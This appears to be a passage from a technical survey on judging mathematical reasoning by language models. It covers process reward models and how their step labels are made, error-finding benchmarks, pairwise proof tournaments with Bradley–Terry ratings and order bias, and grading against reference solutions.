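A developer can train a process reward model instead of prompting a general model. Developers usually take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and train the model on labelled steps. The trained model can score every step without writing out an analysis, so running it on many solutions takes little compute. Its quality depends heavily on the labels.

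Human labels are the most direct source. PRM800K, the best-known collection, has about 800,000 labels that people gave to the steps of 75,000 solutions written by GPT-4. Math-Shepherd, a dataset of about 440,000 solutions, avoids this expense by estimating how likely each step is to lead to the reference answer. If a model finishes the solution K times from the end of step s, the label is

label(s) = (1 ÷ K) Σⱼ 1(aⱼ = reference answer), with j running from 1 to K.

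Here aⱼ is the final answer of continuation j, and the formula gives a soft label. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Either way, the developer needs the reference answer only to make the labels, and the trained model works without it.

The label measures the chance of success, not validity, so C's invalid step would get a label near 1. A valid step can also get a low label. B correctly observes that 5 diagonals leave each of 8 vertices, but if the model forgets to halve the product in six of eight continuations, the label is 0.25. A better model might halve it every time, which would give the same step a label of 1, so the label partly measures the ability of the model that finishes the solution.

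In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), working on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested each model in two ways. The first test was finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions. In the second, best-of-n selection with n = 8, the model chose the best of eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers counted how many of its choices had the right final answer.

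| Source of the step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of a judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels. The judge's verdicts produced a better error finder than the continuations did. Human labels produced an even better one with less than a third of the data, though on different solutions. Their advantage over continuation labels came from harder problems. On GSM8K, where continuations are usually reliable, the score was 74.0 with the Qwen team's continuation labels and 68.2 with human labels. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, it was 19.8 with continuation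 labels and 44.3 with human labels.

In best-of-8 selection, the continuation labels did better than the human ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test counts only final answers, so rejecting a solution like C doesn't improve a model's score. Their results on flawed solutions with right answers support this. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them on average, while one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Several published process reward models had partly turned into outcome evaluators, giving their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. None of the four models in the table beat a majority vote over the same eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time.

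The source of the labels also determines how to combine the scores. With human labels or a judge's verdicts, the product and the minimum both work reasonably well. A model trained on continuations predicts at each step how the solution will end, so multiplying its scores counts the same prediction many times. For these models, Zhang and colleagues got the best selections using only the last step's score.

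To fix this, they kept only solutions for which the continuations and a judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's verdicts. The team's final models, trained on a larger pool filtered the same way, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench but caught only 53.9% and 58.1% of the errors in solutions with correct final answers.

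### Tests of error finding

The solutions in ProcessBench come from twelve models and solve problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. About half have the right final answer. Zheng and colleagues had three experts with doctoral-level training annotate each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed, and dropped the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The remaining cases are therefore clearer than those a judge would meet in practice.

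The experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These solutions came from the open models of 2024, but Ren and colleagues later found a similar pattern, with shortcuts more common on harder problems.

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. That left little room to compare stronger judges, and in October 2025 Pandit and colleagues released a harder test, Hard2Verify. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for proofs or other open-ended answers. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and they marked a step correct only if it was justified as well as true.

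Scores were much lower than on ProcessBench. The larger of the Qwen team's two process reward models dropped from 78.3 to 37.3 on the same task, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. The weak judges failed mainly by approving nearly every step, including unproved generalizations. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment.

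Longer reasoning improved step checking more than majority voting did. When gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for judging single steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 brief checks barely changed the score.

By July 2026, Kong and colleagues had tested judges on 888 university mathematics proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral level. They used the same kind of F1 score as ProcessBench, but applied it to whole proofs. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 scored best, at 76.0. When judges also had to identify the right errors and give sound reasons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored best, at 65.1. A judge can therefore reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason and still get credit if only verdicts are counted.

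Most of the judges were again too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. The judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed the easy cases and kept proofs on which repeated automatic checks disagreed.

### Judges and human graders

On contest proofs, the best judges agree with human graders about as often as the graders agree with each other. *The Open Proof Corpus* gave judges 292 proofs, mostly at high-school olympiad level, without reference solutions, and asked for one verdict per proof rather than one per step.

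| Judge | One check | Majority of five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, after training on the corpus | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, before training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The human figure is the rate at which two graders gave the same verdict, measured on about a tenth of the whole corpus. It doesn't mean that a grader is wrong 9.6% of the time. If graders err independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

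0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 0.05.

The comparison is fair because the models' scores also measure agreement with human verdicts. But it covers only judging solutions as "correct" or "incorrect", and awarding partial credit is harder.

The small R1-Qwen3-8B gained 13 points from training on human verdicts, though some of that gain may depend on the test proofs resembling the training proofs. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than proofs by others. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 83.1% of all proofs. Developers who want a model to check its own solutions should therefore measure that ability separately.

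### Training a verifier to find real errors

In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, described a verifier that they trained to grade proofs without reference solutions. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall but with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier saw only a problem, a proof and the same general grading guidelines for every problem. It had to list the issues it found and give a score. For a predicted score s′ and an expert score s, it earned the reward

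R = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its output had the required format. A score of 1 for a proof that deserved 0.5 would earn 0.5.

A verifier can earn the full value of this reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0, even if the flaw it reports does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. They multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so reporting a nonexistent flaw could reduce it to zero. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.

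The same arrangement could also label new proofs for training. For each proof, the verifier wrote several analyses and the meta-verifier checked every issue they reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it found no legitimate issue in any analysis, the proof received a score of 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

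Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When run at length, this model wrote many candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised those with reported faults. Expert graders found that it had solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Each problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. This is good evidence that the verifier was useful, but it is indirect, because the experts graded only the highest-scoring proofs and so could not tell how many sound proofs the verifier had rejected.

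Kong and colleagues also require unanimity. Their trained verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If each independent check has a 40% chance of catching a certain flaw, a majority vote will usually miss it, but at least one of eight checks will catch it about 98% of the time. However, requiring unanimity also rejects more correct proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, only about 66% of sound proofs will pass all eight. Unanimity also offers no protection against a flaw that none of the checks can detect.

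### Can a judge check what it couldn't solve?

A judge who can't solve a problem may still spot an algebra mistake, but is less likely to notice that a proof misuses an unfamiliar theorem. This is the main limit on judging without a reference solution, and it affects people as well as models. ProcessBench's annotators only had to find errors, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and Zheng and colleagues ended up giving them reference solutions.

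Models that are better at solving problems tend to be better at checking solutions. On Hard2Verify, the judges that caught the most errors were roughly the ones best at solving hard problems. Xia and colleagues found that the better a base model solved MATH problems, the better the version of ReasonEval built on it detected invalid steps. Unfamiliar material is a particular risk. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a small test in which a standard judge identified the errors in eight of ten invalid proofs. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form, in areas the model did not know well.

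But checking may be easier than solving, since the judge doesn't have to find the idea behind the proof. Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own solutions, and on most problems each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is weaker support than it seems. If 60% of a solution's steps are correct, a judge that approves every step judges 60% of them correctly. A higher score shows only that the judge rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

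Naik and colleagues compared two leading models with four smaller open ones as judges of olympiad proofs. The small models were at most about 10% less accurate, but they were less consistent when asked to judge the same proof again. When the small models accepted flawed proofs, the reason was often not a lack of mathematical knowledge. Sometimes they repeated the faulty argument and approved it, and sometimes they supplied a missing justification themselves and didn't mark the gap as an error.

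Better prompts fixed much of this. In one, the judge had to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. With twelve such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors at least once, while with the strictest single prompt it found 108. But it also rejected many correct proofs with these prompts. For practical grading, Naik and colleagues used a new set of twelve checks, including five runs of a general prompt, and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the leading models.

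Models that are good at solving problems can still be poor judges of proofs. In the test by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 59.0% of the undergraduate theorems and gpt-oss-120B proved 20.5%, but their verdicts on other proofs were almost equally unreliable, scoring 54.4 and 55.0. Checking hard proofs seems to require some ability to solve similar problems, but a judge also must not accept an argument just because it looks convincing.

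## Comparing solutions in pairs

A judge that can't reliably determine whether a proof is sound may still be able to pick the better of two proofs. Pairwise comparison requires only that choice, and it doesn't need a reference solution.

### From comparisons to a ranking

The procedure is simple:

1. Show the judge the problem and two solutions.
2. Ask which solution is better, or whether they are equally good.
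3. Ask again with the solutions in the opposite order.
4. Repeat for other pairs and combine the verdicts into a ranking.

A judge comparing two solutions needs a definition of "better". *The Open Proof Corpus* told its judge to penalize some faults lightly, such as a small calculation mistake or a missed case that is easy to handle, and others severely, such as generalizing from a pattern without proof or calling a step trivial when it isn't.

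The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to calculate each solution's win rate, usually counting a tie as half a win. Suppose a judge compares the four octagon solutions, seeing each pair twice, once in each order. In the invented results below, each number shows how often the solution in that row beat the solution in that column.

| | A | B | C | D | Win rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
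| A | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5/6 = 83% | 1.38 |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 4/6 = 67% | 0.66 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 2/6 = 33% | −0.66 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1/6 = 17% | −1.38 |

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each solution i a rating rᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ)).

Two solutions with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a larger gap makes the result more predictable. With the ratings above, A has a 67% chance of beating B, an 89% chance of beating D and a 94% chance of beating C. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the ratings at which every solution's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A met each opponent twice, so its expected number of wins is 2 × (0.67 + 0.89 + 0.94) = 5, as in the table.

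When every pair of solutions has been compared equally often, as here, the model and the win rate produce the same ranking. The model is more useful when some pairs are missing, because it accounts for the strength of the solutions each one was compared with. A solution compared only with C and D can have a high win rate without being any better than B.

### A winner can still be wrong

Pairwise results rank solutions but don't show whether any of them is correct. Suppose the pool contained only C, D and a third solution that guesses 24. A judge that gives weight to reasoning would probably prefer D to both of the others, giving it a win rate of 100% even though its answer, 40, is wrong. Bradley–Terry ratings have the same limitation. Their predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 10 to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged, and no particular rating can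 serve as the threshold for a correct solution.

This matters because many pools contain no correct proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then judged them in a tournament. A single attempt was correct for 26% of problems, while the tournament winner was correct for 47%. More than half of the winners were still wrong, either because all eight proofs were flawed or because the judge chose a flawed proof over a correct one. An evaluator who needs a correct proof therefore has to check the winner separately.

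The judge may also compare the final answers instead of the reasoning. When two solutions give different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and a judge that can solve the problem can identify which. If it checks nothing else, its comparisons amount to outcome evaluation, so A, B and C tie with one another and each beats D. Counting ties as half a win, A, B and C each get a win rate of 67% and D gets 0%.

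One precaution is to tell the judge to prefer the better argument even if its final answer is wrong. Another is to compare only solutions that reach the same answer. The judge then compares C with A and B but not with D, and C's final answer gives it no advantage because A and B have the same one.

### What a tournament costs

Comparing all pairs among n solutions takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, since each solution meets n − 1 others and each meeting involves two solutions. In a knockout, each comparison eliminates one solution, so finding a winner takes n − 1. For 16 solutions, the numbers of calls to the judge are as follows:

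| Method | Each pair in one order | Each pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | 240 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 |
| Scoring each solution once | 16 | – |
| Scoring each solution five times | 80 | – |

With 32 solutions, a knockout needs 31 comparisons and comparing all pairs needs 496, and the gap grows quickly as solutions are added. The judge must also read two solutions for each comparison, instead of one when grading solutions individually.

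A knockout needs few comparisons, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best solution. With 16 entrants, the best solution has to win four times in a row. If the judge picks it 80% of the time, and the judge's errors are independent, the best solution wins the knockout only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. At 90%, it wins 66% of the time. When every pair is compared, the best solution loses only one of its 15 comparisons to a single bad verdict.

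The loss may be small in practice, since the runner-up is often nearly as good or equally correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, comparing every pair among eight proofs took 28 comparisons instead of the 7 in a knockout, and selected a correct proof only about 3 percentage points more often.

### Whether comparing beats scoring

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports results that favour comparison when GPT-4o judges mathematical reasoning. GPT-4o's agreement with humans was 0.88 when it chose the better of two candidate steps, but 0.32 when it scored a whole solution. The step comparisons were also more consistent, at 0.84 against 0.72.

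These figures don't show that comparing two solutions is more reliable than scoring them, because the judge compared single steps but scored whole solutions. A step is shorter than a solution and has fewer places for an error. Agreement by chance is also more likely in the comparisons. A coin toss would match a human's choice between two steps about half the time, but a random score on a scale with several values would match less often. Zhang and colleagues also give no sample size for the test.

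Their main experiment put step comparisons to use in training. At each point in a solution, the model wrote six candidates for the next step and judged them against one another in pairs. Each candidate's score was its number of wins:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ O(sᵢ, sⱼ), over all j ≠ i,

where O is 1 if the model judged step sᵢ better than step sⱼ, given the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise. The model continued from the winner, and the researchers trained it to prefer the best candidate to the worst. If all six tied, it went back a step and tried again.

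After three rounds of this training, a 72-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. The accuracy of a version trained on its own scores for whole solutions fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved with both methods, but more with step comparisons. As in the GPT-4o test, the methods differed both in what they judged (steps or whole solutions) and in how they judged it (comparing or scoring), so the gain could come from either difference.

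Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, where judges either compared or scored complete solutions. Mathematically trained annotators read pairs of solutions and chose which was easier to follow and which needed less calculation. A judge that compared the solutions directly agreed with the annotators 85.3% of the time on the first question and 82.1% on the second. A judge that scored each solution separately from 0 to 10 agreed 66.1% and 66.7% of the time. Comparison clearly worked better here, but both questions were about style, not correctness.

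The best evidence on correctness is the tournament experiment in *The Open Proof Corpus*, in which o4-mini judged the same proofs in four ways without a reference solution. It marked each proof correct or incorrect, scored each from 0 to 7, compared proofs in a knockout tournament, and compared every pair, with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the results. On 60 problems for which humans had graded all eight proofs, both pairwise methods selected a correct proof about 10 percentage points more often than either of the other methods. On 134 problems, comparing every pair improved accuracy by 17 points.

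The two methods that graded proofs separately stopped improving once the pool reached five proofs, while the tournaments continued to improve up to eight. Ties probably explain part of this difference, since a larger pool contains more of them. When a judge approves four proofs, or gives all four a 7, the grades can't be used to choose among them, but a direct comparison can still show which proof is better.

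### The case against tournaments

Ma and colleagues found the opposite. They took 29 problems from 2025 competitions and had o3 write 16 proofs for each, 464 in all. Human experts graded every proof from 0 to 7. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller pools from each problem's 16 proofs, used each method to select one proof from each pool, and averaged the human grades of the selected proofs.

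The paper's own grader chose better proofs than a knockout or an all-pairs tournament at every pool size, though both tournaments did clearly better than choosing at random. With all 16 proofs available, the grader's choices averaged 4.14 points. Always choosing the proof with the highest human grade would have averaged 4.62, which means many pools contained no complete proof. A judge that could only label proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

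However, the grader had advantages unrelated to the scoring format. It used a reference solution and a marking scheme, and took the median of five scores for each proof. Ma and colleagues don't state whether the pairwise judges also had the reference solution or the marking scheme, and they publish no prompt for comparisons. If those judges had only the problem and the two proofs, the experiment changed both the format and the information, and the grader may have done better because it had a reference solution.

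Other results from the same experiment make this explanation plausible. When o3 scored the proofs without any reference material, its selections were much worse than when it had the marking scheme, so the marking scheme made a large difference even though the format was the same. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, where no judge had a reference solution, comparison was better than scoring. The two studies are compatible if a marking scheme helps more than comparison does. Testing this would require giving a scorer and a pairwise judge the same marking scheme and the same number of attempts.

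The two studies agree that labeling each proof correct or incorrect is a poor way to select the best one, because the labels don't rank the proofs the judge approves.

Ma and colleagues also argue that pairwise selection takes much more compute than their grader. Comparing all pairs does take more, but the difference is smaller than it first appears, since scoring each of 16 proofs five times already takes 80 calls. A single knockout tournament among the 16 takes only 15 calls.

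### Order bias

Many judges favour a solution because of its position, often preferring the one they read first. In the table of octagon results, the judge chose a different winner when the order was reversed for three of the six pairs: A and B, B and D, and C and D. Running only one order would have made each of these results look like a real preference.

Running both orders reveals the problem, and the evaluator can then treat a split verdict as a tie. If the judge reports probabilities instead of a simple choice, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average them:

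p′ᵢⱼ = ½ [pᵢⱼ + (1 − pⱼᵢ)].

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that i is better when i comes first, and pⱼᵢ is the probability that j is better when j comes first. Suppose the judge gives B a 90% chance of being better than D when B comes first, but gives D a 60% chance when D comes first. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 150%. The corrected probability for B is ½ × (0.9 + (1 − 0.6)) = 0.65, a much weaker preference than the 90% B got when it came first.

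For training data, discarding doubtful pairs may be better than averaging their verdicts. To create examples for training their models to judge steps, Zhang and colleagues asked a stronger model about each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs that got the same verdict both times. This produces cleaner examples but also removes close calls, so a model trained on the remaining pairs gets little practice with hard comparisons.

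A cheaper option is to randomize the order, run each comparison once and estimate the bias from the results as a whole. Petrov and colleagues do this by adding a term γ to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first beats second) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂ + γ))).

If γ is 0.5, the first of two equally good solutions wins 62% of the time, and the model corrects for this advantage when estimating the ratings. Correcting for the bias this way halves the number of calls, but it assumes the bias is equally strong for every pair. A judge may well rely more on position when two solutions are close in quality.

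### Circular preferences

A judge can also contradict itself across pairs. It might prefer B to D because B has the right answer, D to C because D has a real argument, and C to B because both reach 20 and C is shorter. No ranking of the three solutions fits all three verdicts.

Qian and colleagues measure this by looking at every group of three solutions and counting the groups whose preferences form a circle:

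cycle rate = number of circular triples ÷ [n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6].

With 16 solutions there are 560 triples. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of them on average, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on a triple are cyclic. A cycle rate near 25% means the verdicts contain little usable information about the ranking. A good judge must have a low rate, but a low rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, since one that always preferred the longer solution would have a rate of zero.

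A knockout between three solutions hides a circle because it runs only two of the three comparisons. With the preferences above, if C sits out the first round, B beats D and then loses to C. B or D would also win if it sat out, so the draw decides the result. Comparing all pairs would give each solution one win and show that the judge has no clear favourite.

This circle arose because the judge used a different standard for each pair, so a narrower criterion may help. Qian and colleagues found that when the judge's probabilities are inconsistent, a ranking based only on which solution the judge preferred in each pair is sometimes better than one based on the full probabilities.

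### Judges of unequal reliability

Averaging the verdicts of several judges gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. Qian and colleagues address this by giving each judge k a parameter dₖ in the Bradley–Terry model:

Pₖ(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ) ÷ dₖ)).

The larger d is, the less a judge responds to differences in quality and the closer its verdicts are to random. If two solutions are 2 points apart, a judge with d = 1 prefers the better one with 88% probability, and a judge with d = 4 with only 62%. The method estimates the ratings and the judges' parameters together from the comparisons alone, so it needs no human grades.

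In tests, this method ranked texts more accurately than averaging the judges did, and the judges it identified as unreliable tended to have more circular preferences. But the tests used general writing, such as summaries of news articles, not mathematics.

The method also can't detect an error that most of the judges share. If four judges out of five prefer C to D because C has the right answer, the ratings will follow the majority, and the one judge that read the arguments will look unreliable. Before relying on estimated weights, an evaluator should check them against some human comparisons.

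### Choosing among correct proofs

Comparison is especially useful when both solutions are correct. Both deserve full marks, but a reader may find one easier to follow. Clarity is hard to score on an absolute scale because some problems have short, elegant solutions and others require pages of calculation. Comparing two solutions to the same problem avoids this difficulty.

Petrov and colleagues built a test of such qualities, called ProofRank, from 382 competition problems with known final answers. A judge compares pairs of solutions on ease of calculation and ease of understanding. To measure conciseness, they have a model shorten each proof as much as it can without changing the argument, then divide the original word count by the shortened one. If the ratios of two proofs differ by more than 10%, the proof with the lower ratio, meaning less padding, wins. Over several attempts, the test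 also measures how many different methods a model finds and whether it can use a method on request. Bradley–Terry ratings then combine the results for each quality.

Models differed much more in conciseness than in ease of understanding. Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, and it rated about 1,800 points below DeepSeek-V4-Pro on conciseness. On the scale that Petrov and colleagues use, 400 points equal one unit of r, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would win about 99% of comparisons. On ease of understanding, only 242 points separated the highest and lowest of the main models, so the highest would win 65% of comparisons with the lowest. Apart from the ability to use a requested method, these qualities were only weakly related to how many problems a model solved, with rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.4.

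Two models' solutions to a problem are compared only if both models solved it. To decide whether a model solved a problem, a judge compares its final answer with the reference answer and then checks that the reasoning is complete. In a sample of 200 solutions, this filter was right 93.5% of the time. Without the filter, wrong proofs began to win, because they leave out the difficult part and so can easily be short and simple. Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34.3% of the problems, gained 326 points for ease of calculation, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 93.4%, lost 376.

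Agreement between two annotators was 84.8% on ease of calculation and 80.7% on ease of understanding, but only 58.2% on conciseness. These figures give half credit when only one of the two had a preference. Solutions were wordy in different places, and the annotators disagreed about which passages were unnecessary. Word count could not replace their judgments, because they considered the shorter proof more concise only 42.3% of the time.

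A higher rating is not always better either. An expert may want the shortest proof, while a student may need the steps that an expert would skip. Asking for brevity can also make proofs worse. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged models to be concise, the share of problems the models solved fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points because they began to omit necessary steps.

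## Comparing a solution with a gold step-by-step solution

People have already established that the argument in a reference solution works, so a judge can check where a new solution agrees with it and where it differs. Without a reference, a judge comparing two solutions to the same problem has no assurance that either is correct.

### The procedure

1. Obtain a reference solution and check it.
2. Divide the reference and the solution into steps.
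3. Align the steps by finding each one's counterpart in the other text, if it has one.
4. Judge each step against its counterpart and combine the results into a score.

The reference usually comes with the problem, as a textbook or competition solution. If only the final answer is available, a model can write the steps. In *ProJudge* (2025), the judge first writes a solution that should reach the known answer, then grades the student's steps against it. This takes little effort, but a model given the answer 20 could write something like Solution C, so the steps of a generated reference need checking as well as its answer.

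The comparison can run in either direction. *VideoMathQA* (2025), a test built on mathematical questions about videos, starts from the reference and measures how much of it the solution covers:

score = 10 × (matched steps ÷ steps in the reference), rounded to a whole number.

A coverage score can miss errors that a solution adds. A solution could include every reference step, make a false claim in between and still get 10. The grading prompt in *DRT* (2026) handles this by counting the matched steps first and then separately recording any unsupported claims in them. Other methods check whether each step in the solution is correct. They catch errors in the steps they examine but can overlook omissions, because they judge only the steps that the solution contains.

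### Three ways to align steps

Here are Solutions A and B, divided into steps, with A as the reference.

| Step | Solution A (reference) | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 8 vertices form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs | 5 diagonals leave each of the 8 vertices |
| 2 | 8 of these pairs are sides | 8 × 5 = 40 counts every diagonal twice |
| 3 | 28 − 8 = 20 diagonals | 40 ÷ 2 = 20 diagonals |

The simplest way to align them is by similarity. A program turns each step into an embedding and pairs it with the step whose embedding points in the most similar direction, usually measured by the cosine:

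cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This is fast and needs no judge, but it can only find a step's counterpart. It would probably match D's conclusion to A's, as it should, but a separate check is needed to tell whether D's step is correct.

A second way is to look for the reference's intermediate results, which for A are 28 pairs, 8 sides and 20 diagonals. This makes differences in wording matter less. The judge in *THINK-Bench* (2025) checks the reference steps one at a time and counts each as matched if the solution contains it or clearly expresses the same reasoning. *DRT* also accepts steps that the solution has merged or split.

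This method works badly when a solution uses a different approach from the gold solution. B never produces the number 28, and its 8 is a count of vertices, so a program that searched only for numbers would match it falsely. Under literal matching, B reproduces only one of A's three results, the final 20, and scores 3 out of 10 by the formula above. C also ends in 20, so it scores 3 too, even though B is valid and C is baseless.

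The third way is to have a judge read both solutions and decide which steps correspond. *VideoMathQA* tells its judge to match steps that serve the same mathematical purpose and to reward valid alternatives. The judge could notice that A and B both overcount and then remove the excess. It could also get this wrong, so the quality of the alignment depends on the judge.

### Aligning and judging in one pass

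Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, in *SPARE*, developed a detailed version of the third method to produce training labels for process reward models. The judge goes through the solution once and writes a record for each step:

record = (explanation, problem sentences, other solution steps, reference steps, error types, verdict).

The middle entries list what the judge needs to evaluate the step, and the verdict is +1 for correct or −1 for incorrect. Because the judge does the alignment and judgment together, its explanation can refer to the evidence it has just identified.

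A step may need several counterparts. If a solution contains only "8 × 7 ÷ 2 − 8 = 20", the judge has to check that line against all three steps of A. If the reference is more compressed than the solution, the judge may have to compare several of the solution's steps together with one reference step. About 20% of the steps that the researchers labelled by hand needed more than one counterpart. A step can also align with the problem statement alone, with another step in the same solution, or with nothing. The judge can therefore check B's first step, which has no counterpart in A, against the definition of a diagonal instead of automatically failing it.

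Rizvi and colleagues used Llama-3 8B, a small model, as the judge, with five graded examples in its prompt. They compared its labels with human labels on 30 examples from GSM8K and 56 from MATH.

| Source of the step labels | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Older method that aligns each step with one reference step | 75.6% | – |
| Continuations that reach the reference answer | 87.3% | 76.4% |
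| SPARE | 87.5% | 76.2% |

The older method's figure comes from an earlier paper, so that comparison is less exact than the other. SPARE matched the accuracy of continuation labels while using an average of about 4,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of 10,600.

SPARE misses more incorrect steps than continuations do, but it rejects fewer correct ones. Where a step had a single counterpart, SPARE caught 70% of the incorrect steps and approved 84% of the correct ones, while continuations caught 85% and approved 67%. Where a step had several counterparts, SPARE's figures fell slightly, to 67% and 81%, and continuations approved only 51% of the correct steps.

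This leniency may carry over to models trained on the labels. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on SPARE's labels passed 89.2% of the flawless MATH solutions in ProcessBench but located the error in only 16.0% of the flawed ones. An 8-billion-parameter model located the error in 6.1%. A model trained on the human labels of PRM800K passed 90.1% of the flawless solutions and located the error in 48.0% of the flawed ones. The PRM800K model had about six times as much training data and a different base model, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

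Using the trained models to weight a vote over 20 solutions brought small gains. On GSM8K, a plain vote was right 74.9% of the time, a vote weighted by a model trained on final answers 79.8%, and one weighted by the SPARE-trained model 80.3%, so most of the gain was available without looking at the steps. On MATH-500, the figures were 23.4%, 23.8% and 24.1%.

### Scoring against a reasoning skeleton

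A full reference solution contains details that another correct solution could leave out. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, reduce it to a skeleton, a short list of the assertions they consider necessary for a correct solution. They wrote skeletons of 2 to 10 steps for 150 problems and had Gemini 3 Pro check each step of a solution against them, allowing for paraphrase. A step gets vᵢ = 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a solution with N steps, the process score is

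score = max(0, (10 ÷ N) Σᵢ vᵢ − length penalty − first-error penalty).

The length penalty depends on how far N is from the reference length L:

length penalty = 4r × eʳ, up to a maximum of 3, where r = |N − L| ÷ L.

The penalty is 50% larger for solutions shorter than the reference. If the reference has three steps and a flawless solution takes four, r is 1/3. The penalty is then 4 × 0.333 × 1.396 = 1.86, so the solution loses almost two of its ten points for one extra step.

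The first-error penalty is 5 points if the first step is wrong, and it shrinks the later the first error occurs. This means a mistaken alignment can lower a solution's score sharply. If the judge rejects only B's first step because the skeleton doesn't mention it, B scores 10 × 2/3 − 5 = 1.67.

Zheng and colleagues tested 14 models, which produced 2,100 solutions in all. Final-answer scores averaged 4.74 out of 10 (996 of the 2,100 answers were right), and scores that also count the reasoning averaged 4.36, a gap of 0.38 points. The best scores on the two measures were 5.8 and 5.14, a gap of 0.66. Zheng and colleagues contrast the best final-answer score, 5.8, with the average combined score, 4.36, which makes the gap look larger. The combined score is 30% final answer and 70% process, and this overlap with the final-answer score narrows the gap.

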